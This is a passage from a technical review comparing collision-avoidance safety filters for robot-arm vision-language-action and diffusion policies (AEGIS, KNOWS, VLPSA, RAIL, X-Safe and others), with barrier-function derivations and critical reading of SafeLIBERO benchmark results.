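| With AEGIS, full control | 68.9% | 67.5% | 257.6 |

Safety improves greatly in both settings, but task success improves less and not in every case. With full control, success on the Long suite fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, and the mean episode grew from 420.5 to 455.1 steps.

The table doesn't show how often an episode was both successful and collision-free. For AEGIS with full control, the two separate rates imply only that this happened in between 36.4% and 67.5% of episodes. The mean step counts include episodes that ran out of time, so a method that fails less often gets a lower mean even if its motions are no quicker. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS themselves and counted only successful episodes, it averaged 177.8 steps, compared with 160.6 for the plain policy. Some of the extra steps may come from harder episodes that the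 plain policy never completed, but these figures are not evidence that the filter makes the arm faster.

Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a physical Franka arm, with two tasks at two levels. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but the evidence is a video rather than a set of rates.

### How a filter can raise task success

The filter can raise task success even though it overrides a policy trained to complete the task, because a collision often ruins the task as well. For example, the arm may knock over a carton that comes to rest against the target or hides it from the camera, so the policy can't continue. SafeLIBERO lets an episode run on after a collision, so the scoring doesn't produce this effect.

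The clearest cases are in the per-task table of *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). On one Object task with the obstacle beside the target, the plain policy hit the obstacle in every episode and never completed the task. With AEGIS, 78% of episodes were collision-free and 74% succeeded. Over the whole Object suite, success rose from 36.5% to 84.0% at Level I, but only from 71.0% to 76.5% at Level II. On the Spatial suite the larger gain came at Level II, so crowding around the target doesn't fully explain the differences.

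A filter can also lower success in at least two ways. First, corrections push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table. Hu and colleagues observed that the policy then behaves erratically and may not find its way back to the goal. Long tasks give this more chances to happen, which fits the drop on that suite. Second, after a correction moves the arm off its path, the policy may try to pick up an object that the filter won't let it touch. Wilkinson and colleagues sometimes saw this with their own filter, which guards the whole arm and anything it holds. On the Object suite, their filter cut task success from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%.

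The filter's net effect on task success depends on how often collisions made the unfiltered policy fail. In a scene where that policy seldom hits anything, the filter has few failures to prevent, and any detour it adds only hurts performance.

### AEGIS in other laboratories

Several groups have since run AEGIS as a baseline. Agarwal's run, also on π0.5, had collision and success rates within three percentage points of the original full-control rates. Two other groups reported averages over the four suites.

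| Run by | Policy | Collision-free | Completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, full control | π0.5 | 68.9% | 67.5% | not given |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | π0.5 | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| O'Mahoney and others at Oxford | small state-based network | 64.2% | 35.9% | 26.6% |

Wilkinson and colleagues made four changes to the protocol. They gave AEGIS the true name of the obstacle, which removes errors by the vision-language model, and ran all controllers at 100 steps per second, which shortens the time between corrections. They also adjusted the success criteria and stopped counting simulated contacts in which the visible shapes didn't touch. The first two changes should help AEGIS, and its collision-free rate was about four points higher than in the original run. But the plain policy's rate also rose, by six points, so the new way of counting collisions may explain AEGIS's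 gain.

The Oxford result comes from *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026), which replaced π0.5 with a network of 10 million parameters that reads object positions directly from the simulator. It also dropped about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks as infeasible, because every demonstrated way of handling the object would collide with the obstacle. Although this made the test easier, AEGIS completed barely half as many tasks as in the other runs, and many episodes timed out, while its collision-free rate hardly changed.

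O'Mahoney and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the policy's narrow repertoire. A filter that deflects commands can't supply a route the policy never learned. Their own method trains the policy on demonstrations bent into random arcs and picks a collision-free arc at run time. It reached 52.2% safe success on the same benchmark. They give no result for their network without a filter, so we can't tell whether AEGIS raised or lowered the network's success. Still, the comparison suggests that the collision rate depends mainly on the filter, while the success rate depends much more on the policy.

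The safe success rate of AEGIS varies widely across tasks. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLA policies by reinforcement learning in a learned world model, reports the rate for each of the 16 Level II tasks. The rates range from 2% on two Long tasks to 90% on one Goal task, with a mean of 30.5%. Testing AEGIS on only two or three tasks could therefore give a result far above or below its average.

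### Finding hazards from the policy's own attention

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, before the arm moves, because calling a large vision-language model at every step would take too long. If the obstacle moves later, the ellipsoid stays in the old position. KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, replaces the vision-language model with a signal from inside the policy.

π0.5 is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and weighs them against one another. The weighing takes place in many parallel units called attention heads. In π0.5, one head in the twelfth layer puts most of its weight on whatever object the policy is about to approach. The developers found it by recording every head over four episodes. KNOWS reads this head at each step and takes the object with the most weight for its size as the target. Every other object becomes an obstacle with its own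 ellipsoid and its own constraint in the quadratic program. If no object has a clear lead, KNOWS treats all of them as obstacles, including the one it should grasp.

A segmentation network, which outlines each object in the image, updates the ellipsoids' positions at every step but not their shapes. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, but with segmentation and the program the whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds. This barely fits into the 50 milliseconds between commands, even with the policy running on a separate graphics processor.

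For comparison, the developers built a stand-in for AEGIS that fits one ellipsoid to the simulator's exact outline of the obstacle at the start and never updates it. They also added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle travels between two points for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

| | Collisions, static | Safe success, static | Collisions, moving | Safe success, moving |
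|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Ellipsoid fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

When the obstacle stands still, KNOWS does slightly worse than the fixed ellipsoid, which has oracle perception. KNOWS performs almost as well when the obstacle moves, but the fixed ellipsoid becomes nearly useless. Most of KNOWS's advantage with moving obstacles probably comes from tracking. The experiment can't isolate the attention head's contribution because it has no version that tracks obstacles but identifies the target without that head.

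KNOWS is weakest on the Long suite. At Level II it collided in 39.5% of episodes there, against 14.0% for the fixed ellipsoid, and its task success was 35.0%, against 47.0% for the plain policy. A separate analysis of 80 Long episodes may explain this. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the head's early focus on the target was stronger in the successful one 89% of the time. The signal is therefore least reliable when the policy is going wrong, which is also when a shield is most needed.

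### Constraints inside the action decoder

AEGIS and KNOWS both correct commands after the policy has generated them. Each correction accounts for only the next step, so it tends to be late and large, and the policy can't adapt the rest of its action chunk. English and colleagues move the barrier condition into the process that generates the chunk.

π0.5 refines each chunk of ten commands over ten passes. After each pass, the modified decoder adds up the commands to predict the gripper's next ten positions. It then applies a step-by-step form of the barrier condition, h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h_now, along the whole predicted path. If the path breaks the condition anywhere, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the ten commands that repairs it, and the next pass starts from the repaired version. A collision half a second ahead can therefore shift the first command slightly, and the remaining passes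 can smooth the path around the change.

With γ = 0.9, the gap beyond a 10 mm safety margin can shrink by up to 90% in one step, whereas AEGIS's α of 10 per second allows a reduction of about half per step at 20 steps a second. The looser limit matters less here because the decoder looks further ahead. But once the chunk is complete, the arm carries it out without another check, so it won't respond if an obstacle moves during the half second this takes.

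On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues report 82.8% collision-free episodes and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The largest difference is on the Long suite, where task success was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. They take this as evidence that corrections during generation keep the policy closer to what it learned, so errors don't build up over a long task.

AEGIS and the new decoder were not tested under the same conditions. The figures for AEGIS and the plain policy match the position-only results of Hu and colleagues to the last published digit, so English and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of running both methods again. AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images, whereas the new decoder received exact positions from the simulator. The time limits also seem to differ. On one Object task the new method averaged 484 steps per episode,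 which is impossible under the 300-step limit that applied to AEGIS. Extra time gives a slow, cautious policy more chances to finish, and exact positions remove what Hu and colleagues consider the main cause of AEGIS's remaining collisions. Either difference could produce much of the reported gain even if the new decoder contributed nothing. Isolating the decoder's effect would require running both filters with the same source of obstacle positions and the same time limit.

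## Protecting the whole arm from moving objects

AEGIS guards only the gripper, so it wouldn't have stopped the forearm in this report's opening example from knocking over the glass. It also locates the hazard only once, before the arm moves. Agarwal built a filter that keeps AEGIS's method of naming the hazard and enclosing it in an ellipsoid, but also guards the wrist and forearm and updates the hazard's position as the arm moves.

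### Five ellipsoids in one program

The filter encloses the gripper in one ellipsoid, the wrist in another and the long forearm in three that overlap. It does not cover the elbow or upper arm. Each ellipsoid adds a barrier condition to the quadratic program, and the corrected command must satisfy all five. The conditions use the same α as AEGIS, 10 per second.

The policy commands only the gripper's motion, so the filter has to predict how each command will move the forearm. The simulated arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to place the gripper in a given position and orientation, so the same gripper motion can go with different forearm motions. The filter bases its prediction on the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded motion, but the simulator's controller follows a different rule, so the prediction is approximate. To protect a glass from the forearm, the filter has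 to change where the gripper goes, because it can't move the elbow separately.

Agarwal measured the benefit of the extra ellipsoids by running the filter on stationary hazards with and without them, using the same perception and controller. Collisions occurred in 31.31% of episodes when the filter guarded only the gripper and in 25.19% when it used all five ellipsoids. With exact hazard positions from the simulator, the rate fell from 21.94% to 14.44%.

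### Following the hazard with optical flow

At the start of an episode, the filter selects a grid of pixels around the hazard's centre in a fixed camera's image and keeps those at about the same depth as the centre. It tracks them with optical flow, which estimates how small patches of an image shift from one frame to the next, and takes their median shift as the hazard's movement in the image. To convert this into a position on the table, the filter draws a line from the camera through the shifted centre and finds where it crosses the horizontal plane at the hazard's original height.

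The filter holds the ellipsoid's height, orientation and shape fixed, which suits a carton that slides along a table. If someone lifts or tips the carton, the estimate will be wrong. The filter rejects any shift that is implausibly large or lands on a patch that no longer looks like the hazard. It then keeps the last accepted position and searches nearby for a match.

The filter updates the position every five control steps, or four times a second. An update takes 3.1 milliseconds on a laptop's CPU, whereas running the object detector again takes 458 milliseconds on the same laptop's GPU.

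### The missing velocity term

Although the filter updates the hazard's position, its barrier condition doesn't include the hazard's speed. At every step, the program treats the hazard as stationary. Suppose the hazard moves towards the gripper at speed v while the policy keeps pushing towards the hazard. The filter lets the gripper approach at αh, where h is the gap, so the gap changes at the rate

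dh/dt = −αh − v

This rate is zero at h = −v/α. With α = 10 per second and v = 50 mm/s, the gap settles at −5 mm, so the two ellipsoids overlap by 5 mm. At that depth, the barrier condition makes the gripper retreat at 50 mm/s, the hazard's own speed, and the overlap stops growing. From an initial gap of 20 mm, the ellipsoids touch after 0.16 seconds. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the gripper and the hazard touch, because the gripper's ellipsoid includes some margin.

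If the condition included the hazard's speed v, the gripper could approach at no more than αh − v. At a gap h of 20 mm, the limit would be 150 mm/s instead of 200. Below 5 mm, the gripper would have to back away, and the gap would never reach zero.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) derives a general form of this result. With a suitable barrier function, the guarantee still holds under a bounded disturbance, but for a larger region. The amount by which the region expands increases with the disturbance and decreases as α rises. The proof concerns disturbances to the robot's commands, but a moving hazard changes the gap in the same way. A hand approaching at one metre per second would therefore end up 100 mm inside the boundary, even if the arm could retreat that fast. A higher α would reduce this distance, but at 20 corrections a second it would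 also increase the risk that the arm crosses the boundary between corrections.

A simulation in *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Dai, Khorrambakht et al., 2023) shows how much the velocity term can matter at higher speeds. A disc-shaped robot travels at two metres per second towards a larger disc that approaches at four. The robot steers round the obstacle when the velocity term is included, but collides when it uses a barrier function designed for stationary obstacles.

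The filter would have to estimate the speed for the velocity term from successive positions. An error of 10 mm between two measurements a quarter of a second apart would add a false speed of 40 mm/s. Dai and colleagues smooth the measurements with a Kalman filter, which combines them with a model of the motion. They then treat the obstacle as closer than estimated, by a margin that depends on the uncertainty.

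In Agarwal's tests, the missing term was probably a smaller problem than tracking error. The hazard moved at only 50 mm/s, and the tracked position was typically wrong by almost 50 mm, ten times the overlap that the missing term would cause.

### Results with moving hazards

Agarwal's benchmark uses scenes from SafeLIBERO and moves the hazard along a scripted path. It has six conditions of 624 episodes each, in which the hazard stays still, circles with a radius of 25 mm, shuttles over 300 mm, or moves away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and stops. All motion is at 50 mm/s. The benchmark records a collision when the hazard is more than a millimetre away from its scripted position.

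The table gives averages over the six conditions. OSCBF is another whole-arm filter, which the next subsection describes.

| | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

Agarwal's filter cut collisions by more than half with little change in task success. It had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its small advantage in safe success could be due to chance.

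The advantage of Agarwal's filter over AEGIS depends on how the hazard moves. With a stationary hazard, the collision rates were nearly equal, at 21.15% for Agarwal's filter and 22.76% for AEGIS. When the hazard moved 50 mm and stopped, the rates were 25.32% and 42.47%. When it circled, AEGIS had more collisions but also slightly more safe successes, 50.32% against 48.72%. The circle was small, so the hazard never got far from where AEGIS first located it.

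The benchmark is also weak evidence about a person who reaches quickly into the arm's path, because its moving hazards are a fairly mild test. When the hazard moved 50, 150 and 300 mm away, the plain policy's collision rate was 72.76%, 53.04% and 45.99%, probably because the hazard increasingly left the arm's working area. In the 300 mm condition, Agarwal's fixed ellipsoid still reduced collisions from 45.99% to 30.29%. The moving obstacles in *Your Model Already Knows* were a harder test, and an ellipsoid fixed at the start was nearly useless against them.

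### OSCBF and the shape of the hazard

*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) introduced OSCBF. It covers a Franka Panda arm with 21 spheres and also represents obstacles as spheres. The gap between two spheres is the distance between their centres minus both radii. OSCBF can correct joint torques, whereas AEGIS corrects the gripper's velocity.

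Torque control requires a second barrier condition because a torque changes the arm's acceleration and can't change its approach speed instantly. OSCBF therefore defines a second quantity, h₂ = dh/dt + αh, which is negative whenever the arm is approaching too fast for its current gap. It then limits how fast h₂ may fall, as the ordinary condition does for h. This makes the arm start braking before it reaches the speed limit. It also lets OSCBF account for the arm's mass and torque limits, which AEGIS leaves out.

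OSCBF weighs changes to the gripper's motion separately from changes to the rest of the arm's posture, to avoid needless movement of either. In simulation, Morton and Pavone used it to enforce more than 400 constraints at 1,000 corrections a second.

Yet in Agarwal's benchmark, OSCBF's collision rate was 8.2 to 36.7 percentage points higher than that of his filter across all six conditions. The spheres that OSCBF uses to model the arm stop short of the open fingertips, whereas the ellipsoids in AEGIS and Agarwal's filter enclose the whole gripper with some margin. OSCBF could therefore treat the arm as clear of a glass that a fingertip was about to hit.

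In the 300 mm condition, Agarwal also ran OSCBF with the hazard enclosed in a sphere instead of the fitted ellipsoid. Its collision rate fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which is not significantly different from his filter's 22.44%. The sphere probably helps because it adds clearance around any object that isn't spherical, which compensates for the unguarded fingertips. For example, a bottle might fit into an ellipsoid that extends 100 mm above and below its centre but only 30 mm to each side. A sphere around this ellipsoid extends 100 mm in every direction, so the arm has to stay 70 mm further from the bottle's sides.

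The test shows that the choice of shapes can explain most of the difference in this condition, and Agarwal doesn't conclude that filtering torques protects less than filtering gripper commands. But the original difference was only 9.3 points, one of the smallest of the six. With stationary hazards on SafeLIBERO, OSCBF collided in 66.88% of episodes and Agarwal's filter in 27.00%. Agarwal didn't report a sphere test there, so it isn't clear that extra clearance would close the larger gap.

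### What real perception costs

Agarwal replaced oracle perception with real perception in stages to find out how many collisions were due to perception errors. All runs used the 300 mm condition.

| Source of the hazard's shape and motion | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% | 65.87% | 60.10% |
| Shape from the detector, true motion | 20.19% | 68.59% | 60.90% |
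| Shape from the detector, motion from optical flow | 22.44% | 64.74% | 56.57% |
| The same, with a vision-language model naming the hazard | 22.44% | 64.58% | 56.41% |
| No filter | 45.99% | 67.63% | 42.15% |

Estimating the shape from camera images added 1.76 percentage points to the collision rate, and tracking by optical flow added another 2.25. Tracking also caused most of the loss in safe success. Letting the model name the hazard added nothing on average, but in six of the 624 episodes the model gave the same wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. If this error recurs with a particular object, the filter could leave that object unprotected every time.

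The complete system retained 85% of the reduction in collisions that oracle perception achieved. Even with oracle perception, the arm disturbed the hazard in 18.43% of episodes, so better cameras or tracking could remove only a small part of the remaining collisions. Possible causes of the rest include the unguarded elbow, the approximate prediction of the forearm's motion, the delay between corrections, and other objects that the arm pushes into the hazard. Agarwal doesn't separate these.

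Tracking more often than once a second hardly helped, because optical flow had roughly the same position error at every update rate. The collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% whether the filter updated the position at every step or once a second. With one update every four seconds, it rose to 29.97%, almost the same as with a fixed ellipsoid.

Agarwal also reran the detector at regular intervals instead of using optical flow, but this reduced collisions no more than a fixed ellipsoid did. The program accepted a new detection only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted position, so that it would not switch to another object. Once the hazard had moved further than that, the program rejected correct detections too, and it accepted a new one in only 184 of 624 episodes. With a stationary hazard, the collision rate was 8.81 points higher with repeated detection than with the fixed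 ellipsoid, because the fitted shape changed from one frame to the next.

### How far an object must move

A one-millimetre threshold counts very small disturbances of the hazard, including any the robot caused without touching it, such as by pushing a bowl into it. Agarwal therefore also counted the episodes in which the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the hazard.

| Averages over the six conditions | Moved more than 1 mm | Also touched by the robot |
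|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 65.62% | 53.85% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 13.17% |

The four systems rank in the same order under both criteria, but the size of the benefit differs. Agarwal's filter reduced collisions by 58% under the displacement criterion and by 76% when contact was also required. Among the episodes that exceeded the displacement threshold, 82% involved contact under the plain policy and 48% under the filter. The filter mostly prevents direct hits, so a larger share of the remaining collisions is indirect.

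Wilkinson and colleagues found a similar shift when they tested VLPSA, the whole-arm filter described at the end of this section. The simulator detects contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface, so it sometimes reports contact between objects that are visibly apart. When they excluded these cases, 89% of the plain policy's collisions remained, but only 41% of VLPSA's did. Counting every contact the simulator reports can therefore make a good filter look worse than it is.

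A looser criterion can hide differences between filters. When Agarwal replayed the stationary benchmark's episodes with a threshold of 10 mm, the advantage of adding ellipsoids to guard the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper shrank from 6.12 to 5.12 percentage points. Most of this advantage came from preventing displacements below 50 mm, so a 50 mm threshold would have missed it.

The right threshold depends on the object. A milk carton that moves two millimetres is usually unharmed, but for a hot pan or a person's hand, contact matters even if nothing moves. The simulator can record both displacement and contact, so a study can report both and let readers choose.

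### Avoided collisions that become failures

Agarwal's run that guarded only the gripper helps explain why safe failures rose from 1.50% to 21.94% with stationary hazards. The shares below follow from the published rates. The hazard's ellipsoid stayed fixed in both filtered runs.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 15.06% | 44.94% | 1.50% | 38.50% |
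| Gripper guarded | 51.56% | 14.06% | 17.13% | 17.25% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm guarded | 52.88% | 8.74% | 21.94% | 16.45% |

Guarding the gripper accounts for most of the rise in safe failures but also more than triples safe successes. Adding ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm reduces unsafe successes by about five points, but it increases safe failures by nearly five points and safe successes by only 1.3.

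One reason is that the policy observes the result of a correction only when it generates its next action chunk. If something blocks the forearm's path to the dish, the policy would need to approach from another side, but it receives no signal to do so. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back into the policy.

### When the program has no solution

Agarwal's filter falls back on the policy's original command when the quadratic program has no solution. A stationary arm satisfies every condition while all five gaps are positive, so apart from numerical failures of the solver, the fallback can happen only after one of the arm's ellipsoids overlaps the hazard's. This could occur if the hazard moves toward the arm or the tracker's estimate jumps. The filter would then stop protecting the hazard just when the arm is closest to it. Agarwal doesn't report how often this happens.

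Other filters treat this case differently. KNOWS makes an emergency stop, which is safer unless the hazard is moving towards the arm. OSCBF relaxes its constraints but heavily penalises each violation, so it still favours commands that keep the arm away from the obstacle. Morton and Pavone note that this usually works but is not guaranteed to. Relaxing the constraints still seems a better default than using the policy's own command, which ignores the hazard.

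### Tests on a physical arm

Agarwal also tested the filter on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. In each of four tasks, the arm had to place an object, such as a sugar cube in a cup, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. He ran each task four times with the filter and four times without it.

| | Touched the hazard | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
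| With the filter | 3 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

From these totals, between 8 and 11 of the filtered episodes were safe successes, compared with between 2 and 5 of the plain ones, so the filter did better even in the least favourable case. The trials show that the system can run on a physical arm, and their results point in the same direction as the simulated ones. But they don't give a reliable collision rate, because there were only 16 episodes and a person carrying a hazard by hand can't repeat a motion exactly.

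### VLPSA and the held object

Wilkinson and colleagues designed VLPSA to protect the arm from everything around it, not just one named hazard. It uses depth sensors to build an occupancy map, which divides the workspace into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. VLPSA then calculates a single barrier function for the whole map by solving Poisson's equation, with the function set to zero on every obstacle's surface and curving downwards in the free space between obstacles.

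In one dimension, for example, with walls at x = 0 and x = L, the distance to the nearest wall rises steadily to the midpoint and then falls, with a sharp corner where the nearest wall changes. A barrier condition needs a slope at every point, but the distance has no slope at the corner. Solving h″ = −2 with h = 0 at both walls instead gives h = x(L − x), which is smooth and positive everywhere between them. In three dimensions, the same equation gives a smooth function around obstacles of any shape, so VLPSA doesn't need to fit ellipsoids.

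VLPSA applies the barrier condition at points spread over the arm's surface. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the whole surface is safe if every part of it is within a distance ε of one of these points and the points stay outside obstacles enlarged by ε. With ε set to 10 cm, the arm in that paper needed only 30 points, but this added a 10 cm margin around each obstacle. Reducing ε to 5 cm raised the number of points to 121.

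When the gripper picks something up, VLPSA adds points around the held object, whereas Agarwal's five ellipsoids don't change. VLPSA also includes the velocity term that Agarwal's filter lacks, and it commands the seven joints directly, so it can move the elbow without changing the gripper's path.

On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues compared VLPSA with their own run of AEGIS.

| | Collision | Task success | Safe success |
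|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 23.3% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but about the same average rate of safe success. Most of the avoided collisions became safe failures, which made up 39.1% of VLPSA's episodes and 18.6% of AEGIS's. Safe success rates differed widely within individual suites. On the Long suite, VLPSA had 50.2% safe success and AEGIS 26.0%, but on the Goal suite AEGIS had 76.8% and VLPSA 53.2%.

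Most of VLPSA's advantage in avoiding collisions came from protecting the held object. Without the points on the held object, its collision rate was only 3.7 percentage points below that of AEGIS. The benchmark may understate the value of protecting the rest of the arm, since most of its obstacles are where the gripper or the held object would hit them.

VLPSA's 8.8% is not comparable with the 27.00% that Agarwal's filter had on the same benchmark. VLPSA received noiseless depth readings and made corrections 100 times a second, compared with 20 for Agarwal's filter. The two studies also counted collisions differently.

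Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why collisions remained. VLPSA can't avoid an obstacle that no sensor has observed, and it can't protect a held object that slips far from its original place in the gripper. The third reason is specific to the simulator. If the arm touches the invisible part of an object's simplified shape, the contact can push the arm off its commanded path and into the visible part.

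On a physical robot, a fast obstacle can be well ahead of its position on the map, and avoiding it may require joint speeds that the arm can't reach. The base can't move out of the way at all. VLPSA also has to remove the target object and its destination from the map, since it would otherwise stop the robot from touching them. It clears a box around each, so another object inside either box could lose its protection too.

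The physical tests used a Franka FR3 arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm twice placed a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The barrier function stayed positive throughout, and the arm resumed the task whenever the space cleared. These tests were demonstrations and did not provide collision rates or a repeated comparison against the plain policy.

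## Braking and action masking for diffusion policies

The barrier-function filters of the last two sections correct one command at a time and need an emergency rule when no command meets their conditions. Another group of shields plans the emergency stop in advance. Before the arm executes the next part of an action chunk, the shield checks that the arm could still brake to a stop afterwards without hitting anything. Developers have tried these shields mainly on diffusion policies, whose chunks give the shield future motion to check.

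### Everywhere the arm could be

The check relies on reachable sets. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) defines the reachable set of a system at time t as all the states it could be in by then, from any possible starting state and under any input within its limits. The space that a body could fill in those states is its reachable occupancy. For an arm that follows a known plan, this is a narrow tube around the plan, as wide as the arm plus its tracking error. For a person, it is a region around each body part that grows with time, because the person's movement is unknown except for a limit on its speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) gives 1.6 metres per second as an example of such a limit. Its shield encloses arm links and body parts in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), which makes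 overlaps quick to compute.

Suppose the next part of the plan takes 0.1 seconds and braking after it takes another 0.2. By the end, a hand could be 48 cm from where the sensors last located it. For each short interval within these 0.3 seconds, the shield checks whether the space the arm would occupy overlaps the space the hand could occupy. Checking each interval separately allows the arm to pass safely through a place that the hand can't reach until later. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm executes the next 0.1 seconds of the plan. Otherwise, it uses the stop that passed the previous check.

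The arm therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever the policy proposes, as in the black-box version of Simplex. This guarantee holds only while people's speed, measurement errors and tracking errors stay within the assumed bounds.

### RAIL checks the plan

*RAIL* (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning; Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to imitation learning among stationary obstacles. In its manipulation tests, the policy plans 32 actions, and the arm executes the first 8 or 16 before the policy plans again. RAIL checks this first part, the head plan, and then searches for a stop that could follow it. The search is fairly easy because a stop doesn't have to accomplish anything, so one number per joint is enough to describe it. If the check or the search fails, the arm follows the last verified stop. Once the arm is stationary, the policy can try again.

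The policy specifies positions only at separate moments, but a collision can happen in between. RAIL bounds how far each joint could turn in each short interval. A joint that starts at speed v turns by at most vδ + ½aδ² in an interval δ, where a is the largest acceleration in the demonstrations plus a small margin. For example, if v = 1 rad/s, a = 10 rad/s² and δ = 50 ms, the limit is 0.0625 radians. A turn of that size moves a point 70 cm from the joint by about 4 cm. RAIL encloses every position within these limits in one volume and rejects the plan if the volume touches an obstacle. The volume is deliberately too large, so RAIL may reject a safe plan, but it won't accept a colliding one if the acceleration bound holds.

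Jung and colleagues first tested RAIL on a point-shaped robot in a maze. They deliberately made the unfiltered policy unsafe by training it on runs that touched the walls. The table shows results for the medium maze, averaged over three sets of 100 episodes.

| | Task success | Colliding steps | Safe success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5.2% | 15% | 278 |
| The same, steered by a safety classifier | 100% | 4.6% | 18% | 285 |
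| Stopping planner alone | 58% | 0% | 58% | 692 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 0% | 97% | 310 |

The planner that supplies the stops is safe but often can't find a way through the maze. RAIL combines it with the policy, which can find a way through but hits the walls, and this adds about 30 steps per episode. The classifier, which steers the policy towards actions it predicts to be safe, barely helped.

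In the second, harder test, a simulated arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and place it in another. Jung and colleagues used a diffusion policy and ACT, a transformer-based imitation policy, and ran five training seeds of each for 50 episodes.

| | Task success | Colliding steps | Safe success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 27.2% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 0% | 68% | 1,385 |
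| ACT | 74% | 35.4% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 0% | 58% | 1,294 |

The unfiltered policies succeeded partly by pushing the clutter aside. With RAIL, the diffusion policy completed fewer tasks overall but more tasks safely, while ACT's safe success rate fell by four percentage points. Episodes with the diffusion policy took almost twice as long. In one of them, the policy proposed several unsafe plans for getting through a narrow gap before it proposed one that RAIL accepted.

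RAIL's effect also depended on how often the policy replanned. Jung and colleagues compared eight differently configured policies in each of four settings. When the diffusion policy replanned after 8 actions, RAIL raised safe success for all eight, by 9.25 percentage points on average. With ACT and 16 actions between plans, it lowered safe success by 7.2 points on average. Jung and colleagues emphasise that at least one policy improved in every setting, but this is weak evidence that RAIL helps. If each policy ran for 50 episodes, as in the main test, the difference between two runs would typically vary by about ten points by chance. The best of eight would then probably show a gain even if the filter had no effect. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the consistent gain with frequent replanning.

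On a physical Franka arm, RAIL guided a diffusion policy safely past wine glasses and stacked blocks. Without RAIL, the policy broke the safety rules. Jung and colleagues give no rates for this test. Each plan took 0.42 seconds to compute, so the policy had to start planning while the arm was still moving, using a prediction of what it would observe at the end of the current part of the motion. Camera images are harder to predict than joint angles, which makes RAIL hard to apply to VLA policies.

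### X-Safe masks the action

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous masking, which compresses the whole range of possible actions into a safe region. X-Safe does not need a braking model because it moves the arm in small steps among obstacles that stay still or seldom move, so holding position is always safe.

X-Safe works in joint space, where each point represents a complete posture of the arm, with one coordinate per joint. Obstacles have complicated shapes in this space, but a simulator can quickly check whether a posture collides. X-Safe starts with a box of all the postures the arm could reach in one step and samples 1,024 of them, plus extra ones near the current and proposed postures. If too many collide, it traces a line from each colliding posture back towards the current one, finds the last free point, and cuts the box there with a flat boundary. It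 then samples again, for up to 12 rounds. The result is a polytope, a flat-sided region that is almost free of collisions.

X-Safe stops cutting when a statistical test shows with 99.5% confidence that less than 2% of the polytope's volume collides. This guarantee is weaker than RAIL's because it concerns the polytope as a whole, and the policy could keep choosing actions from the part that collides. The confidence also falls with each action in a chunk, to 96% for eight actions. The formula in the supporting proposition requires about 2,100 samples for these values, roughly twice the number listed in the published settings, so the guarantee may not hold exactly as stated.

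The masking step then shortens the proposed action without changing its direction in joint space. Suppose a joint can turn by at most 1 degree per step, and the polytope's boundary is 0.6 degrees away. X-Safe multiplies every action in that direction by 0.6, so a proposal of 1 degree becomes 0.6 degrees, and an already safe proposal of 0.5 degrees becomes 0.3 degrees. Projection would also put the first proposal on the boundary, but it would leave the second unchanged. With masking, only the largest possible action reaches the boundary, so the arm slows down early and spends less time almost touching things.

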